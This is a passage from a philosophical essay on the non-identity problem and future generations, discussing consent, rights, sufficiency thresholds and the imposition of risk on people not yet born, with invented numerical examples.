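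His case differs from Ada's because he could have lived without going to the camp, while she could not have lived without the risky policy. That difference matters for whether the community could have respected her right. But if his gladness doesn't amount to permission, it is hard to see why hers should.

Hallie Liberto, who treats non-identity cases as a kind of exploitation in a 2014 article, also denies that an assumed waiver settles whether anyone has wronged the person. If exploitation is the right model, Ada resembles the factory workers, who might gladly take their jobs again, though that would not make their wages fair. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) argue that, once we grant that someone has wronged the victim, Parfit's test of later endorsement can show only whether he is nonetheless better off existing.

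Boonin gives the objection a firmer basis in his 2014 book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would agree if he could, or because he will agree when he wakes up. According to Boonin, we can reasonably expect the same agreement from a child born below the threshold.

Magnusson finds both kinds of consent inadequate. The unconscious patient already has an interest in staying alive, so we can ask what he would have wanted at the time. Before conception, there is nobody with an interest in anything. Magnusson adds that even if a possible person could choose, a choice between a bad life and no life would be like handing over your money at gunpoint. This comparison is weaker, because a gunman threatens to take something from his victim, while on Magnusson's own view nobody loses anything by never existing.

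Later consent fails for a different reason. Suppose the patient wakes up and objects to the operation on religious grounds that the surgeon had no way of knowing about. The surgeon did nothing wrong, so the patient's later reaction cannot be what made the operation permissible. It is also not enough that the surgeon could reasonably expect him to agree, because a cult could then permissibly brainwash an unconscious stranger, knowing that he would be grateful. Magnusson thinks that existence distorts people's judgement in a similar way, since they adapt to bad conditions and picture never having existed as a loss. That seems too dismissive of the man who wrote to *The Times*, who may have judged his life accurately. Even without Magnusson's claim, the cult example shows that approval is poor evidence that an act was permissible if the act itself produced the approval.

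McMahan's worry that the good things in a child's life may make up for the harm does not depend on what the child says. Harman answers that the safe policy would have produced similar good things, in other people's lives, without the harm. This is a strong reason against the risky policy, but Ben's happiness does not refute the claim that Ada has received enough to cancel her complaint. To refute it, Harman needs her further claim that benefits do not easily justify causing harm, even when they are larger than the harm. Preventing a worse harm of the same kind justifies causing harm much more readily, which is why a surgeon may cut a patient open.

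### Woodward's and Caney's rights

Even if Ada hasn't waived her right, nobody could have given her a life above the threshold, so it is hard to see how the community failed in a duty to do so. According to Magnusson, Woodward replies that the wrong lies in creating someone whose rights cannot be fulfilled, which he likens to making a promise you know you cannot keep. Suppose you promise to help a friend paint her house, knowing that a heart condition rules out physical work. You aren't to blame for the condition, but you have wronged her by making the promise. On this account, the community is at fault for incurring a duty to Ada that it knew it could not meet.

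For policies like the burial of nuclear waste, Woodward proposes a more specific right against policies that policymakers know will poison, injure or kill people, at least when a safer policy exists and nothing weighty justifies the dangerous one. Harman objects that Woodward gives no independent reason for thinking we have exactly this right. He denies that people have a right not to lose an arm if amputation is necessary to save their lives, so it is unclear why they should have a right not to be poisoned by waste without which they would not exist. She also thinks the promise model leaves out the most important thing about a child with a bad start in life, which is the harm to the child.

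Simon Caney's 2010 account is simpler. He treats human rights as minimum protections and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that others wrong a person when they foreseeably place her below a morally required minimum. He relies on rights to life, health and subsistence. Herrler notes that Caney deliberately words these rights less demandingly than the human rights treaties do, so that opponents have less to object to.

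Boonin also objects that philosophers posit a threshold above a life barely worth living only because it gives the answer they want. This objection has some force against Woodward's right, which has a built-in clause about alternatives, but less against a general minimum. Existing children have rights to adequate food, shelter and care, whatever we think about the non-identity problem, and Magnusson argues that a right to be born into conditions where those rights can be met follows from them. He adds that if people can be wronged without being made worse off, the lower standard of a life barely worth living is the one that needs a special defence.

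Rights to a minimum do little for people who are above it, like Ada at 110. Parfit imagines a community that uses up resources and still leaves its distant successors much better off than itself. He thinks no plausible theory gives these successors a right to the even better lives that other people would have had if the community had conserved.

### Kumar's standpoints

Parfit instead proposes a duty, owed to nobody in particular, to bring about better lives. Kumar thinks this duty alone would leave out something important, because people usually give the duties they owe one another priority over other considerations. If we owed such duties to our contemporaries but not to future people, it would be hard to say what is wrong with putting present jobs ahead of the climate.

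He therefore starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Such principles are meant for anyone in a given type of situation, and we could never act on them if we first had to learn the particular wishes of everyone affected, so we assess them from standpoints. A standpoint is a general description of people in certain circumstances and the reasons they typically have, such as reasons to want security against bodily injury. According to Martin's *Navigating Nonidentity* (2024), Kumar compares this with employment. We can work out how an employer ought to treat an employee without knowing who either of them is, and an actual employee can complain because she fits the description.

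Kumar had already applied this idea to the non-identity problem in his 2003 article *Who Can Be Wronged?* Anyone living in the further future has reason to object to a principle that lets earlier people cut her life short to make their own lives slightly better. Earlier people would give up much less under a principle that forbade this. So the future standpoint supports an entitlement, held by whoever is eventually born and fits that standpoint. If nobody who fits it is born, Kumar says, the choice was still wrong but wronged no one.

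On Kumar's account, a person can be wronged without being harmed. Her complaint is that the wrongdoer failed to act as she was entitled to expect, whether or not she ended up worse off. Kumar infers that even exposing people to a serious risk can wrong them.

It also explains why regret does not settle whether the choice was permissible. Looking back, Ada cannot wholly regret the choice because she does not regret existing. But the people who made it knew nothing about her. They had to justify it to future people under a general description, and Kumar does not include an interest in coming to exist among the reasons that belong to that description. Ada can therefore blame them for a choice she cannot wholly regret. Kumar admits that her blame is less personal than usual, since their choice showed a poor attitude to the lives of future people in general and not to hers in particular.

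Martin thinks this generality is the problem. If the objection belongs to the standpoint itself, contractualism is about what we owe to types of people, though it was supposed to be about what we owe to each other. If the objection belongs to Ada, but only because the policy leaves people of her type worse off than people of that type would otherwise have been, she is not really objecting on her own behalf. Martin's example is a choice between two treatments for a painful disease, each of which suits different patients. The cheaper one helps less. A patient whom only the cheaper treatment suits should not object to it on the grounds that patients in general would do better on the other one, since she would get nothing if the other were chosen. Her standpoint has to be described narrowly enough to include that fact.

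This is a good objection to comparative complaints, but Martin expressly leaves aside complaints that appeal to a sufficiency threshold. Ada at 70 can object on her own behalf that she is below the threshold, without mentioning Ben. It is still disputed whether owing her life to the policy should count against her. Martin agrees with Kumar that a standpoint need not include an interest in existing. If that is right, combining Kumar's standpoints with Caney's minimum makes Ada's case the stronger one, though anyone who thinks the policy benefited her by bringing her into existence will still see her complaint as ungrateful.

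### Future people in the law

Courts have been more cautious than philosophers about giving rights to people not yet born. In its 2021 order on Germany's Climate Change Act, the Federal Constitutional Court held that neither unborn persons nor entire future generations enjoy "subjective fundamental rights", which are rights held by individuals. But Herrler notes that, according to the court, the state's duty to protect life and health can also create an objective duty to protect future generations. That is closer to Parfit's duty owed to nobody in particular than to Kumar's entitlements. The complainants won in part because the law would restrict their own freedom later in life, so the case did not depend on the rights of people not yet born. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which legal and human rights experts adopted in 2023, recognise future generations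 as holders of human rights, but they do not bind states. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing obligations, and did not declare that unborn people hold rights.

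## What counts as enough

Ada has a complaint at 70 but not at 110 because the examples set the threshold at 100, which is an invented number. The level of the real threshold determines how many future people a policy can wrong. Meyer and Roser favour a sufficiency threshold, but sufficientarians disagree about what that involves.

### Three theses, two strengths

The modern debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1987 that if everyone had enough money, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. He thought a person has enough when she is content with what she has, or when it is reasonable for her to be content with it. In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, Casal (2024) separates two theses in such views. The positive thesis is that each person should have enough to avoid deprivation. The negative thesis is that no further principle of distribution, such as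 equality, applies once everyone has enough.

Most of the criticism targets the negative thesis. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) quotes Casal's example of a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. The hospital then receives a donation of spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and good films, and its administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. This seems unfair, but the negative thesis implies that there is nothing to object to.

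Liam Shields proposed the shift thesis as a milder alternative. It holds that our reasons to benefit people change in weight at the threshold but need not disappear, so people above it may still have weaker claims of justice. According to *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (2017), this lets sufficientarians accept a more modest threshold, because they can still object to inequalities above it.

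Sufficientarians also disagree about how much priority people below the line should have. In the strong form, the priority is absolute. If the line is at 100, raising one person from 99 to 99.5 comes before raising a million people from 101 to 200. In the weak form, the priority shrinks to zero as a person approaches the line, and large benefits to people above the line can outweigh small benefits to people below it. Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes the basic idea as giving "at least some priority" to the badly off. Meyer and Roser defended the strong form in 2009, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the weak form as more plausible between generations.

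### From a life worth living to just institutions

Four invented people, born in 2150, show how much depends on the threshold. A boy lives in constant pain and dies at six. A farmer has a life worth living but no safe water, and dies at forty of a treatable illness. A clerk is healthy and well fed but has no say in how her country is run and no time for play. A teacher has everything the others lack, but she is much poorer than the people who would have lived if an earlier generation had chosen differently.

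If the threshold is a life worth living, only the boy has a complaint. Parfit's Risky Policy then wrongs none of its victims, since he stipulates that their lives are worth living. Some philosophers defend a slightly higher threshold for conceiving a child, on which parents wrong the child only if its lifespan and potential for development are drastically reduced, especially if it is also in pain. They may set the threshold this low because a higher one would tell many people not to have children. That reason has less force for a government choosing an energy policy, which can choose the safer policy without asking anyone to remain childless.

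Meyer and Pölzler, in *Basic Needs and Sufficiency*, hold that the present generation ought to enable future generations to meet their basic needs, such as drinkable water, food and health care. A person who cannot meet a basic need necessarily suffers severe damage. Lack of food, for example, leads to apathy, organ damage and death, whatever the person's nationality or religion. By this standard, the farmer has a complaint as well as the boy. One advantage of needs over preferences is that we can predict them, whereas future people may want quite different things than we do. Income is a poor substitute for needs as a standard, because people with the same income can fare very differently. The list of needs is still open to dispute, though a project at the University of Graz has produced one with ten entries. Casal counts insecurity as a form of deprivation, which raises the question of whether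 living under a grave risk is already a shortfall.

Martha Nussbaum sets the line by ten central capabilities, meaning things people are actually able to do and be, including life, bodily health, emotions, play and control over one's environment. She holds that a decent political order must secure a threshold level of each for every citizen. A person below the threshold on any one of them suffers a failure of basic justice, however high she is on the others, so the clerk has a complaint too. Nussbaum's view also doesn't fit well with scoring a life by a single number, because a high average can hide a shortfall in one capability.

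John Rawls sets the threshold for a whole society, at "the conditions needed to establish and to preserve a just basic structure over time". If earlier people left the clerk's country unable to sustain just institutions, both she and her richest neighbour have a complaint.

### Thresholds set by equality or by priority

The teacher has no complaint under any of these standards, but she would if the threshold were relative. Meyer and Roser consider two relative thresholds, one based on the average well-being of a person's contemporaries and the other on the average among the earlier people whose decisions led to her existence.

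Meyer and Roser reject basing the threshold on how future people fare relative to either their contemporaries or the earlier generation. If only the comparison with contemporaries matters, any level of well-being is acceptable as long as all future people fare equally badly. If only the comparison with the earlier generation matters, a poor generation owes its successors no more than poverty, even when it could save enough to lift them out of it. Treating equality between generations as valuable in itself also implies that it is in one respect worse if future people are better off than we are. They allow that relative differences can help fix the threshold, but think it must mainly reflect how well people fare in absolute terms.

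They also consider the priority view, on which a benefit matters more if it is larger, goes to more people or goes to people who are worse off. The difficulty is the number of future people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand living people are at 110 and ten million future people are at 200. If each living person gave up 30 points, each future person would gain a tenth of a point. The living would lose 30,000 points in total and the future people would gain a million. Even if each point lost counted twenty times as much as each point gained, the priority view would require the sacrifice. It would leave the living at 80, below the threshold, for the sake of gains that nobody would notice.

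Strong sufficientarianism rules this out, because people above the line can never outweigh people below it. But Meyer and Roser concede in a footnote that weak sufficientarianism can have the same implication as the priority view, since enough small benefits above the line will eventually outweigh a benefit below it. The weak form, which the encyclopedia favors, therefore has the same problem unless its defenders also hold that benefits above the line count for little or nothing as a matter of justice.

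Another objection is that the priority view sets no sensible limit on population. It can favour a huge generation of badly off people over a smaller, comfortable one, because the larger generation contains more people to benefit. Sufficientarianism does better here, since it allows only as many people as can all have enough.

Meyer and Roser add that we know too little about the technologies and ways of life of remote generations to compare people's overall well-being, though we can estimate their basic needs fairly reliably. They do not think all of this applies to people who live at the same time, among whom they find the priority view plausible.

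### Whether the line rises with wealth

A relative threshold has the strange result that some people could have a complaint against us in a future made rich by AI, while no one might have one after a catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is two thirds of the average level in a person's own time, and the average today is 150, so the threshold is 100. If an AI windfall raises the average to 600, the threshold rises to 400, and a person at 300 has a complaint against us even though she is twice as well off as the average person today. If a catastrophe instead leaves everyone at 70, the threshold falls to about 47, and everyone has more than enough.

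The threshold should still take some account of when and where a person lives. John Stuart Mill thought that people should not have a child unless the child would have "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence", and what is ordinary varies from age to age. Meyer and Roser note that a tolerable minimum in a rich country requires different goods from one in a poor country. They also point out that self-respect depends on access to the occupations and roles that a person's society values.

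One can allow for this by separating needs from what philosophers call their satisfiers, the particular goods and services that meet them. Suppose that in a rich future, doctors see only patients who own an expensive device. A woman without one has no health care, even if her income would have seemed comfortable in 1950. Her need is the same as ours, but it costs more to meet. Schuppert, in *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs*, argues that future generations should be able to choose among a range of satisfiers for each need, and accepts that this requires more of people alive now.

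Some evidence suggests that the threshold need not rise forever. Casal reports that above a certain point, people with more resources do not say they are more satisfied, and that satisfaction in North America apparently peaked in the 1950s. But people's satisfaction adapts to their circumstances, so this is weak evidence about what they need.

Medicine is the hardest case. Suppose the rejuvenation treatments Bostrom imagines become available, and a woman who cannot get them dies at 85 while her neighbours live for centuries. By today's standards she has had a full life. But if health care is a basic need, and she died of something doctors could have treated, it is hard to see how her need was met. Needs-based sufficientarians may have to say that a new cure can raise the threshold, even though a general increase in wealth does not.

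### Whether any line is arbitrary

Richard Arneson objects that a small change in the things that matter morally should not make a large difference to what we ought to do. With an absolute threshold it does, since a person who improves from 99.9 to 100 can lose all her priority. He also argues that the features philosophers use to justify a threshold come in degrees. Arthur Ripstein, for example, wants everyone to have the resources for meaningful agency, and Arneson replies that no single level of agency generates demands of justice.

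Meyer and Roser answer by distinguishing needs from wishes. If you need something that I merely wish for, you should have it first, because you would be badly off without it and I would not. The threshold therefore belongs at the point where going without something leaves a person badly off. They offer this only as a sketch, and it does not fully answer Arneson, since being badly off also comes in degrees.

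Timmer collects several other replies. One is that day and night are different even though there is no exact moment when one turns into the other. This reply is good enough for clear cases, such as someone who struggles to find food and clean water in a ruined civilisation. Another is that some goals are satiable, meaning that people can meet them completely. Someone who is free from deprivation can't become more free from it. In Casal's example, once a starving stranger has had enough food, more food does nothing for his nutrition. This makes a threshold for food easier to defend than one for income, where more is always possible.

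Timmer also distinguishes natural thresholds, which we discover, from political ones, which we adopt because the most plausible account of what people owe one another requires some threshold. He thinks a political threshold can be somewhat arbitrary without being objectionable, provided that a fair democratic procedure sets it and people can challenge it. This works much less well between generations, because future people cannot vote on the threshold or challenge it before the decision that affects them, and the people who can vote have an interest in keeping it low. He also suggests treating anyone whose position is unclear as if she were below the line, which would partly correct that bias.

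Arneson's point about sudden jumps has less force when the threshold is used to measure harm. Someone at 99 has a shortfall of only 1, so her complaint is presumably slight, and it shrinks to zero as she approaches 100. But the choice of threshold is still arbitrary, and it affects everyone below the threshold. Moving it from 100 to 90 reduces Ada's shortfall from 30 to 20, which cuts any compensation proportional to the shortfall by a third.

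### Three rules for people below the line

Sometimes it is impossible to bring everyone up to the threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 100, as before, and a government can afford only one of two programmes. One lifts ten people from 95 to 100, and the other lifts four people from 40 to 52. Sufficientarians have proposed three rules for such cases: maximise the number of people who reach the threshold, minimise the total shortfall, or give priority to the worst off.

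| What the rule measures | Ten people, 95 to 100 | Four people, 40 to 52 | Five people, 40 to 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reach 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction in total shortfall | 50 | 48 | 60 |
| Reduction in squared shortfalls | 250 | 5,184 | 6,480 |

The last row shows one simple way to express priority. Squaring each person's shortfall makes a point of well-being count for more the further below the threshold she is.

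Counting how many people reach the line favours the ten, however many people are at 40, because moving them to 52 still leaves them below it. Minimising total shortfall also favours the ten, by 50 to 48, but would favour the poorer group if it had a fifth member. Priority to the worst off favours the poorer group whether it has four members or five. The encyclopedia objects that the first two rules often sacrifice the worst off for people who are badly off but closer to the line. It prefers the priority rule, which does this only when the better-off group is much larger. If the priority rule squares each shortfall, for example, it would take 208 people at 95 to outweigh the four at 40.

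These figures assume that the same fourteen people exist whatever the government does. A policy that changes who is born does not raise anybody's level, but the rules can still compare its results. If one policy leads to ten people at 100 and four at 40, and another leads to a different ten at 95 and a different four at 52, the verdicts are the same as before, because they depend only on people's levels.

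Difficulties arise when the number of people changes too. The surest way to minimise total shortfall is to have no children, while maximising the number of people above the line favours an overcrowded world. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, considers maximising the proportion above the line, but finds a counterexample. A parent of four children, two of them severely disabled, gets a big raise. The money could pay for care that would bring one of the two, Charlie, up to sufficiency, so that three children out of four had enough, or it could pay for five more healthy children, so that seven out of nine did. The rule favours having more children, but most people would help Charlie. Rendall therefore adds that bringing existing lives up to sufficiency comes before adding new ones, though this does not settle how living people's claims rank against those of future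 people in general.

### Rendall's deterrence case

Rendall's main criticism is that sufficiency cannot fully solve the non-identity problem. His article opens with a country that faces a powerful enemy and builds nuclear weapons instead of a larger army. Deterrence works for eight generations, and within a few of them nearly everyone owes their existence to the bomb. Then a war kills two thirds of the population, and every later generation struggles to survive in a brutish and polluted world. Rendall thinks the country may not have wronged the people alive when the war came, because they too stood to gain from deterrence and had bad luck. Later generations, by contrast, are born into a damaged world.

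Sufficiency explains what is wrong in the deterrence case, since the survivors' descendants live in destitution. Rendall objects that an appeal to basic needs is "too undemanding", because it does not explain why it would be wrong to leave future people much poorer than ourselves but still above the threshold. His example is Gregory Kavka's pill, which heightens sexual pleasure when taken before intercourse but causes a mild birth defect such as a missing thumb. Pausing to take it also changes which child the couple conceive. A life without a thumb can be well above any plausible threshold, yet taking the pill seems wrong. The deterrence case would raise the same problem if the country recovered just enough to lift later generations above the threshold.

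Rendall proposes a further duty to leave future people their fair share. A doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation exploits the patient, even though the patient gains more from the operation than the doctor does. Similarly, parents who take the pill take more than their share, even if the child is glad to be alive. Rendall accepts that we cannot usually exploit distant generations in the strict sense, since we don't use them or cooperate with them, except when we leave them public debts. But he thinks we can still cheat them of their just inheritance. The size of that inheritance depends on one's theory of justice, so it is no easier to specify than the threshold.

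This is a good objection to the negative thesis, but it doesn't count against the positive thesis, and Rendall himself holds that sufficiency must come before equity. A sufficientarian who accepts the shift thesis could treat the claim to a fair share as one of the weaker claims people have above the threshold.

The fair share is less useful for showing that a choice has wronged a particular person. Rendall compares future people to tenants in a housing shortage, with ten flats for a thousand applicants. If the law lets applicants waive their right to a habitable flat, landlords will choose those who do. Each successful tenant may be glad of the arrangement, because without it someone else would have got the flat, but tenants as a class do worse. In the same way, particular future people may gain from a choice that shortchanges future people as a class, which Rendall calls "impersonally unjust".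 Ada at 110 could say that her generation received too little, but on this account the injustice is to future people as a class, and she herself has lost nothing.

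## Whether exposure to risk is already a shortfall

Every example so far has given people a definite level, such as Ada's 70 or Chloe's 35, but policymakers cannot know such figures in advance. The government that licensed the AI system took the risk that people like Chloe would have poor lives. Chloe might instead have lived well above the threshold, and it is not obvious whether she would still have had a complaint.

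There are three ways to understand a threshold right when the outcome is uncertain:

- On the outcome reading, a choice wrongs a future person only if she in fact falls below the threshold.
- On the probability reading, a choice wrongs her if, when people made it, the chance that someone in her position would fall below the threshold exceeded the risk limit. The risk limit is the highest probability of falling below the threshold that others may permissibly impose on a person.
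- On the security reading, safety is part of what counts as enough, so living under a grave risk is itself a shortfall.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk limit is 1 percent and a community buries nuclear waste in a way that gives anyone born in 2150 a 10 percent chance of a life below the threshold. Whether a woman born that year has a complaint depends on how the threshold right is interpreted and on what happens to the waste.

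| What happens | Outcome reading | Probability reading | Security reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waste leaks and ruins her life | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint |
| The waste could leak at any time in her life but never does | No complaint | Complaint | Complaint |
| Engineers remove the waste before she is born | No complaint | Complaint | No complaint |
| The community buries it so well that the chance is only 0.1 percent, but it leaks and ruins her life | Complaint | No complaint | Complaint |

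The outcome reading fits the threshold account of harm that Meyer and Roser defend, since a person who never falls short has not suffered threshold harm. But if two communities bury identical waste and an earthquake strikes only one of the sites, the outcome reading implies that only that community has wronged anybody. A defender can accept this, because the other community may still have acted wrongly without wronging anyone. The greater difficulty is that people need guidance when they choose, before anyone knows whether an earthquake will come.

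The last row illustrates the opposite worry, that the outcome reading treats bad luck as a wrong. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, points out that a fatal traffic accident is not a human rights violation if the roads are reasonably regulated and nobody was careless. He concludes that injury is neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. In his view, institutions usually violate human rights by raising the risk to people's basic interests above an acceptable background level. Nobody could have raised Chloe's risk, because she never had a lower one, so the test for her has to be whether her risk was above the acceptable level.

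### Putting someone at risk before she exists

It may seem that nobody can have put Chloe at risk. Without the licence she would never have existed, so it cannot have raised her chance of a bad life.

Kumar replies that this misunderstands what a risk is. On a common view of probability, a person's risk of something is the proportion of a group, called the reference class, to whom it happens. To estimate his chance of going bald before fifty, Kumar would look at what proportion of men of a similar age, background and ethnicity do. The figure applies to him only as a member of that group. Which group to use depends on why one wants to know the risk, and if the purpose is to judge a decision, it has to be a group the decision-makers could have known about.

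Kumar gives the example of a couple whose doctors tell them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may carry a mutation linked to severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Even if the child never carried the mutation, Kumar thinks the parents put it at risk, given what they knew, and were lucky. In the same way, a community can put "people who will live in the further future" at risk without knowing who they will be.

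This reply works better for the size of a person's risk than for how much a policy added to it. Take the group of everyone born in 2150, and suppose its members face a 10 percent risk if the community buries the waste and none if it does not. The policy adds 10 points to their risk. The people who will be born in 2150 only if the community buries the waste also face a 10 percent risk, but there is no risk without the burial to compare it with, because none of them would exist. If the complaint is about added risk, Kumar therefore needs a reason to prefer the wider group. The probability reading requires no such reason, because it depends only on whether the risk was above the limit, and 10 percent is above 1 percent for both groups. It also avoids Martin's objection that Kumar's standpoints leave out facts that matter to the person complaining.

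Kumar thinks people can be wronged without being harmed. On his view, a reckless driver who speeds past while you are teaching your child to ride a bicycle wrongs you both, even if neither of you is hurt. He sees no sharp line between imposing a risk and causing harm, since harm is just a risk that came true. This is plausible for the woman who spends her whole life near the waste, but less so for the woman born after engineers have removed it, who may reasonably be unconcerned. Kumar can allow for her reaction, because he thinks that whether someone suffered harm may affect what she is owed.

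### Whether a risk is a harm in itself

Philosophers disagree about why even living people should have rights against risk. Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, the outline of a research project, traces the debate to Robert Nozick's work in 1974. Nozick treated a right against a risk of harm as being as strong as the right against the harm itself. Almost everything we do puts someone at some risk, so such rights would forbid almost everything, a problem known as the paralysis objection. Nozick considered allowing risky acts and compensating the victims afterwards, or banning risky acts altogether, but neither solution is satisfactory.

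David McCarthy argued in 1997 that the strength of a right against risk depends on how bad the harm would be, discounted by its probability. With invented numbers, a right against losing 30 points for certain would have a strength of 30, and a right against a 1 percent chance of the same loss would have a strength of 0.3. On this account, ordinary activities infringe only very weak rights, which modest benefits can outweigh, and imposing a risk is wrong only because of the harm that might follow.

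Others think that exposure to risk is bad in itself. Meyer, Schuppert, Stelzer and colleagues (2018), in *Risk and Rights*, discuss a case in which one person points a gun at another and pulls the trigger, when neither knows whether it is loaded. It isn't. Even if the victim never noticed the gun, it seems that something bad was done to him. There are several explanations of what it was:

- Claire Finkelstein says that exposure to a risk lowers a person's welfare, and on accounts like hers this is because people prefer not to be exposed. One problem is that people often prefer that others take risks. Someone who never drives may still want there to be delivery vans.
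- John Oberdiek says that a risk takes away safe options and so reduces a person's autonomy. If a neighbour lays a mine on one of two paths to your house, you have lost a safe route even if you always take the other. Meyer and colleagues reply that a minuscule risk that nobody knows about hardly reduces anyone's autonomy. And if any narrowing of options infringed a right, a well-qualified person would infringe the rights of the other applicants whenever she applied for a job.
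- Adriana Placani, one of the four co-authors of *Risk and Rights*, argues that imposing a risk, at least intentionally, can express a lack of respect and so damage a person's interest in dignity.
- Stephen Perry lists dignity among a person's primary interests, along with life, health and freedom of movement. He has also suggested an instrumental defence of a right against risk, based on the good that recognising it would do. A defence of that kind doesn't require the risk to be a harm in itself.

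Finkelstein's and Oberdiek's accounts, taken literally, run into the non-identity problem, because the licence did not lower Chloe's welfare from some higher level or take away safe options she once had. Both accounts can be repaired by saying that everyone is entitled to a minimum of safety or a minimum range of safe options, which makes them versions of the security reading. Placani's account needs less repair, since people can show disregard for whoever comes after them without making anyone worse off. But it applies best to deliberate choices, and many risks to future people are side effects that nobody thought about.

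The project outline notes that accounts like Finkelstein's and Oberdiek's must also specify how the strength of a right against risk varies with the size of the risk, or they will face the paralysis objection again. It proposes that the right should be stronger for someone who is more averse to the risk, because her aversion shows how much she values what the right protects. We cannot know how averse people in 2150 will be, so their rights would have to rest on general human interests.

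### Safety as part of having enough

The security reading is closest to the work of the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit on disadvantage among people living now. They write about functionings, which are the things a person manages to do and be, such as being healthy or having a home. In *On Fertile Functionings*, they say it matters that people can sustain their functionings over time as well as enjoy them at a certain level, and that they are free from the worry of being constantly at risk. Martha Nussbaum took up the idea under the name "capability security". Wolff holds that a good society offers its citizens "genuine opportunities for secure functionings".

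People's worry about losing a functioning does not always match their ability to sustain it. A family whose house stands on undiscovered waste may lose its health at any time without worrying about it, while a family that believes a false rumour about waste worries even though it is safe. If only worry mattered, a government could raise people above the threshold by keeping the danger secret, so the security reading must depend mainly on whether people can reliably keep what they have. Worry can still be a harm in itself. Meyer and colleagues note that people who live under a permanent threat of floods or droughts may suffer psychologically even if no disaster ever reaches them.

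Their discussion of climate engineering gives a good example of lasting insecurity. One generation could cool the Earth by injecting gases into the lower stratosphere to make the atmosphere reflect more sunlight. This would mask the accumulated carbon dioxide without removing it, so later generations would have to keep up the injections for a long time or face abrupt and possibly very damaging warming. On the security reading, those generations might have a shortfall even if the injections never stopped, because they would depend on a system they could not safely switch off.

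Whether exposure to risk is a shortfall depends partly on whether well-being is a single score. Suppose a woman's well-being is 120 and the threshold is 100, but there is a 10 percent chance that her well-being will drop to 40. Her expected level is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 40 = 112. If safety is just one contribution to her total, she has enough, and a rich society could always make up for danger with comfort. She has a shortfall only if safety has its own minimum that wealth cannot replace, as each capability does in Nussbaum's theory. That is a demanding claim, but most people would say that a well-paid worker in a mine that might collapse at any moment lacks something basic.

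If grave risks are shortfalls, so are grave risks that nobody created, such as the risk of a huge volcanic eruption. People living near the volcano would be below the threshold although nobody had wronged them. That is acceptable as long as whether people are below the threshold and whether they have been wronged remain separate questions. If even a slight danger counted, nobody in history would have had enough, which would be more troubling. The security reading therefore needs its own cut-off for when a risk is grave, just as the probability reading needs the risk limit.

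### The risk limit

A risk limit is the simplest answer to the paralysis objection. A careful cyclist has some chance of killing a pedestrian, but that chance is far below any plausible limit, so she infringes nobody's right. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder argues more generally for qualifying the right. Our actions constantly create risks for others, so a right against all of them would require drastic restrictions on freedom, but an ethics based on rights cannot treat imposing risks as insignificant either.

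Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that any such limit would be vague, and that rights against risk would multiply. But the limit seems no vaguer than the sufficiency threshold. Although each of us would have rights against many strangers, very few of those strangers would breach them.

Dennis McKerlie's objection is harder to answer. A theory that looks at each person's risk separately will recommend spreading risk thinly, so that nobody bears enough to have a complaint. If one policy gives 1,000 people a 10 percent chance of falling below the threshold, and another gives a million people a 0.01 percent chance, each can be expected to put 100 people below it. But if the limit on each person's risk is 1 percent, only the first policy wrongs anyone. A defender can say that a right protects each person from an unfair gamble, and that other parts of morality deal with the total number of victims.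 This seems right, but it means a limit on individual risk can't be the whole ethics of risk.

It is also unclear where the limit should be. Meyer and colleagues want one that neither forbids every policy that might lead to a death nor permits anything as long as humanity survives, and that doesn't favour the living over future people or the reverse. They also worry about cases where every option is bad. A fixed limit doesn't help there because every option exceeds it, while a flexible one makes it easy for people to excuse whatever suits them as the lesser evil.

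Sven Ove Hansson's solution is for the members of a society to agree on which risks they may impose on one another. Future people cannot take part in that agreement, so the nearest substitute might be a rule that people may impose a risk on later generations only if they would accept the same risk themselves for the same benefits.

The probability reading also needs a probability, which may not exist. Meyer and colleagues distinguish probabilistic risk, where we know the possible outcomes and can assign a probability to each, from uncertainty, where we have only partial probabilities or none, and ignorance, where we don't even know all the outcomes. Climate science often works with ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 100 percent. If the estimated risk to future people runs from 0.5 to 5 percent and the limit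 is 1 percent, someone has to decide whether the limit applies to the middle of the range or the top. Applying it to the top protects future people better, but if the range is very wide, it brings back much of the paralysis.

### Weighing risks instead of limiting them

Meyer and Stelzer (2018), in *Risk-Averse Sufficientarianism*, propose a rule for choosing between policies that all carry some risk of violating rights. They reject strong sufficientarianism, which they think would forbid any act with any chance of causing someone to fall below the threshold. When every available climate policy carries such a chance, the strong form would forbid them all. They start from the weak form, which allows trade-offs.

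Their rule, which they have since developed further, is to estimate each policy's possible outcomes, weight them by probability and choose the policy with the best expected result. They weigh benefits as the priority view does, giving the most weight to benefits that let people meet their basic needs. The rule is risk-averse because it gives potential losses more weight than potential gains, so a higher chance that people will fall or stay below the threshold counts strongly against a policy.

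One simple way to give shortfalls extra weight, using invented numbers, is to subtract 5 times a policy's expected shortfall from its expected level. Suppose the threshold is 100 and a safe policy leaves everyone at 105. A risky policy has a 95 percent chance of leaving everyone at 120 and a 5 percent chance of leaving everyone at 40, which is 60 below the threshold. Its expected level is 0.95 × 120 + 0.05 × 40 = 116, so without the extra weight it would rank above the safe policy. Its expected shortfall is 0.05 × 60 = 3, so its final score is 116 − 15 = 101, which is lower than the safe policy's 105.

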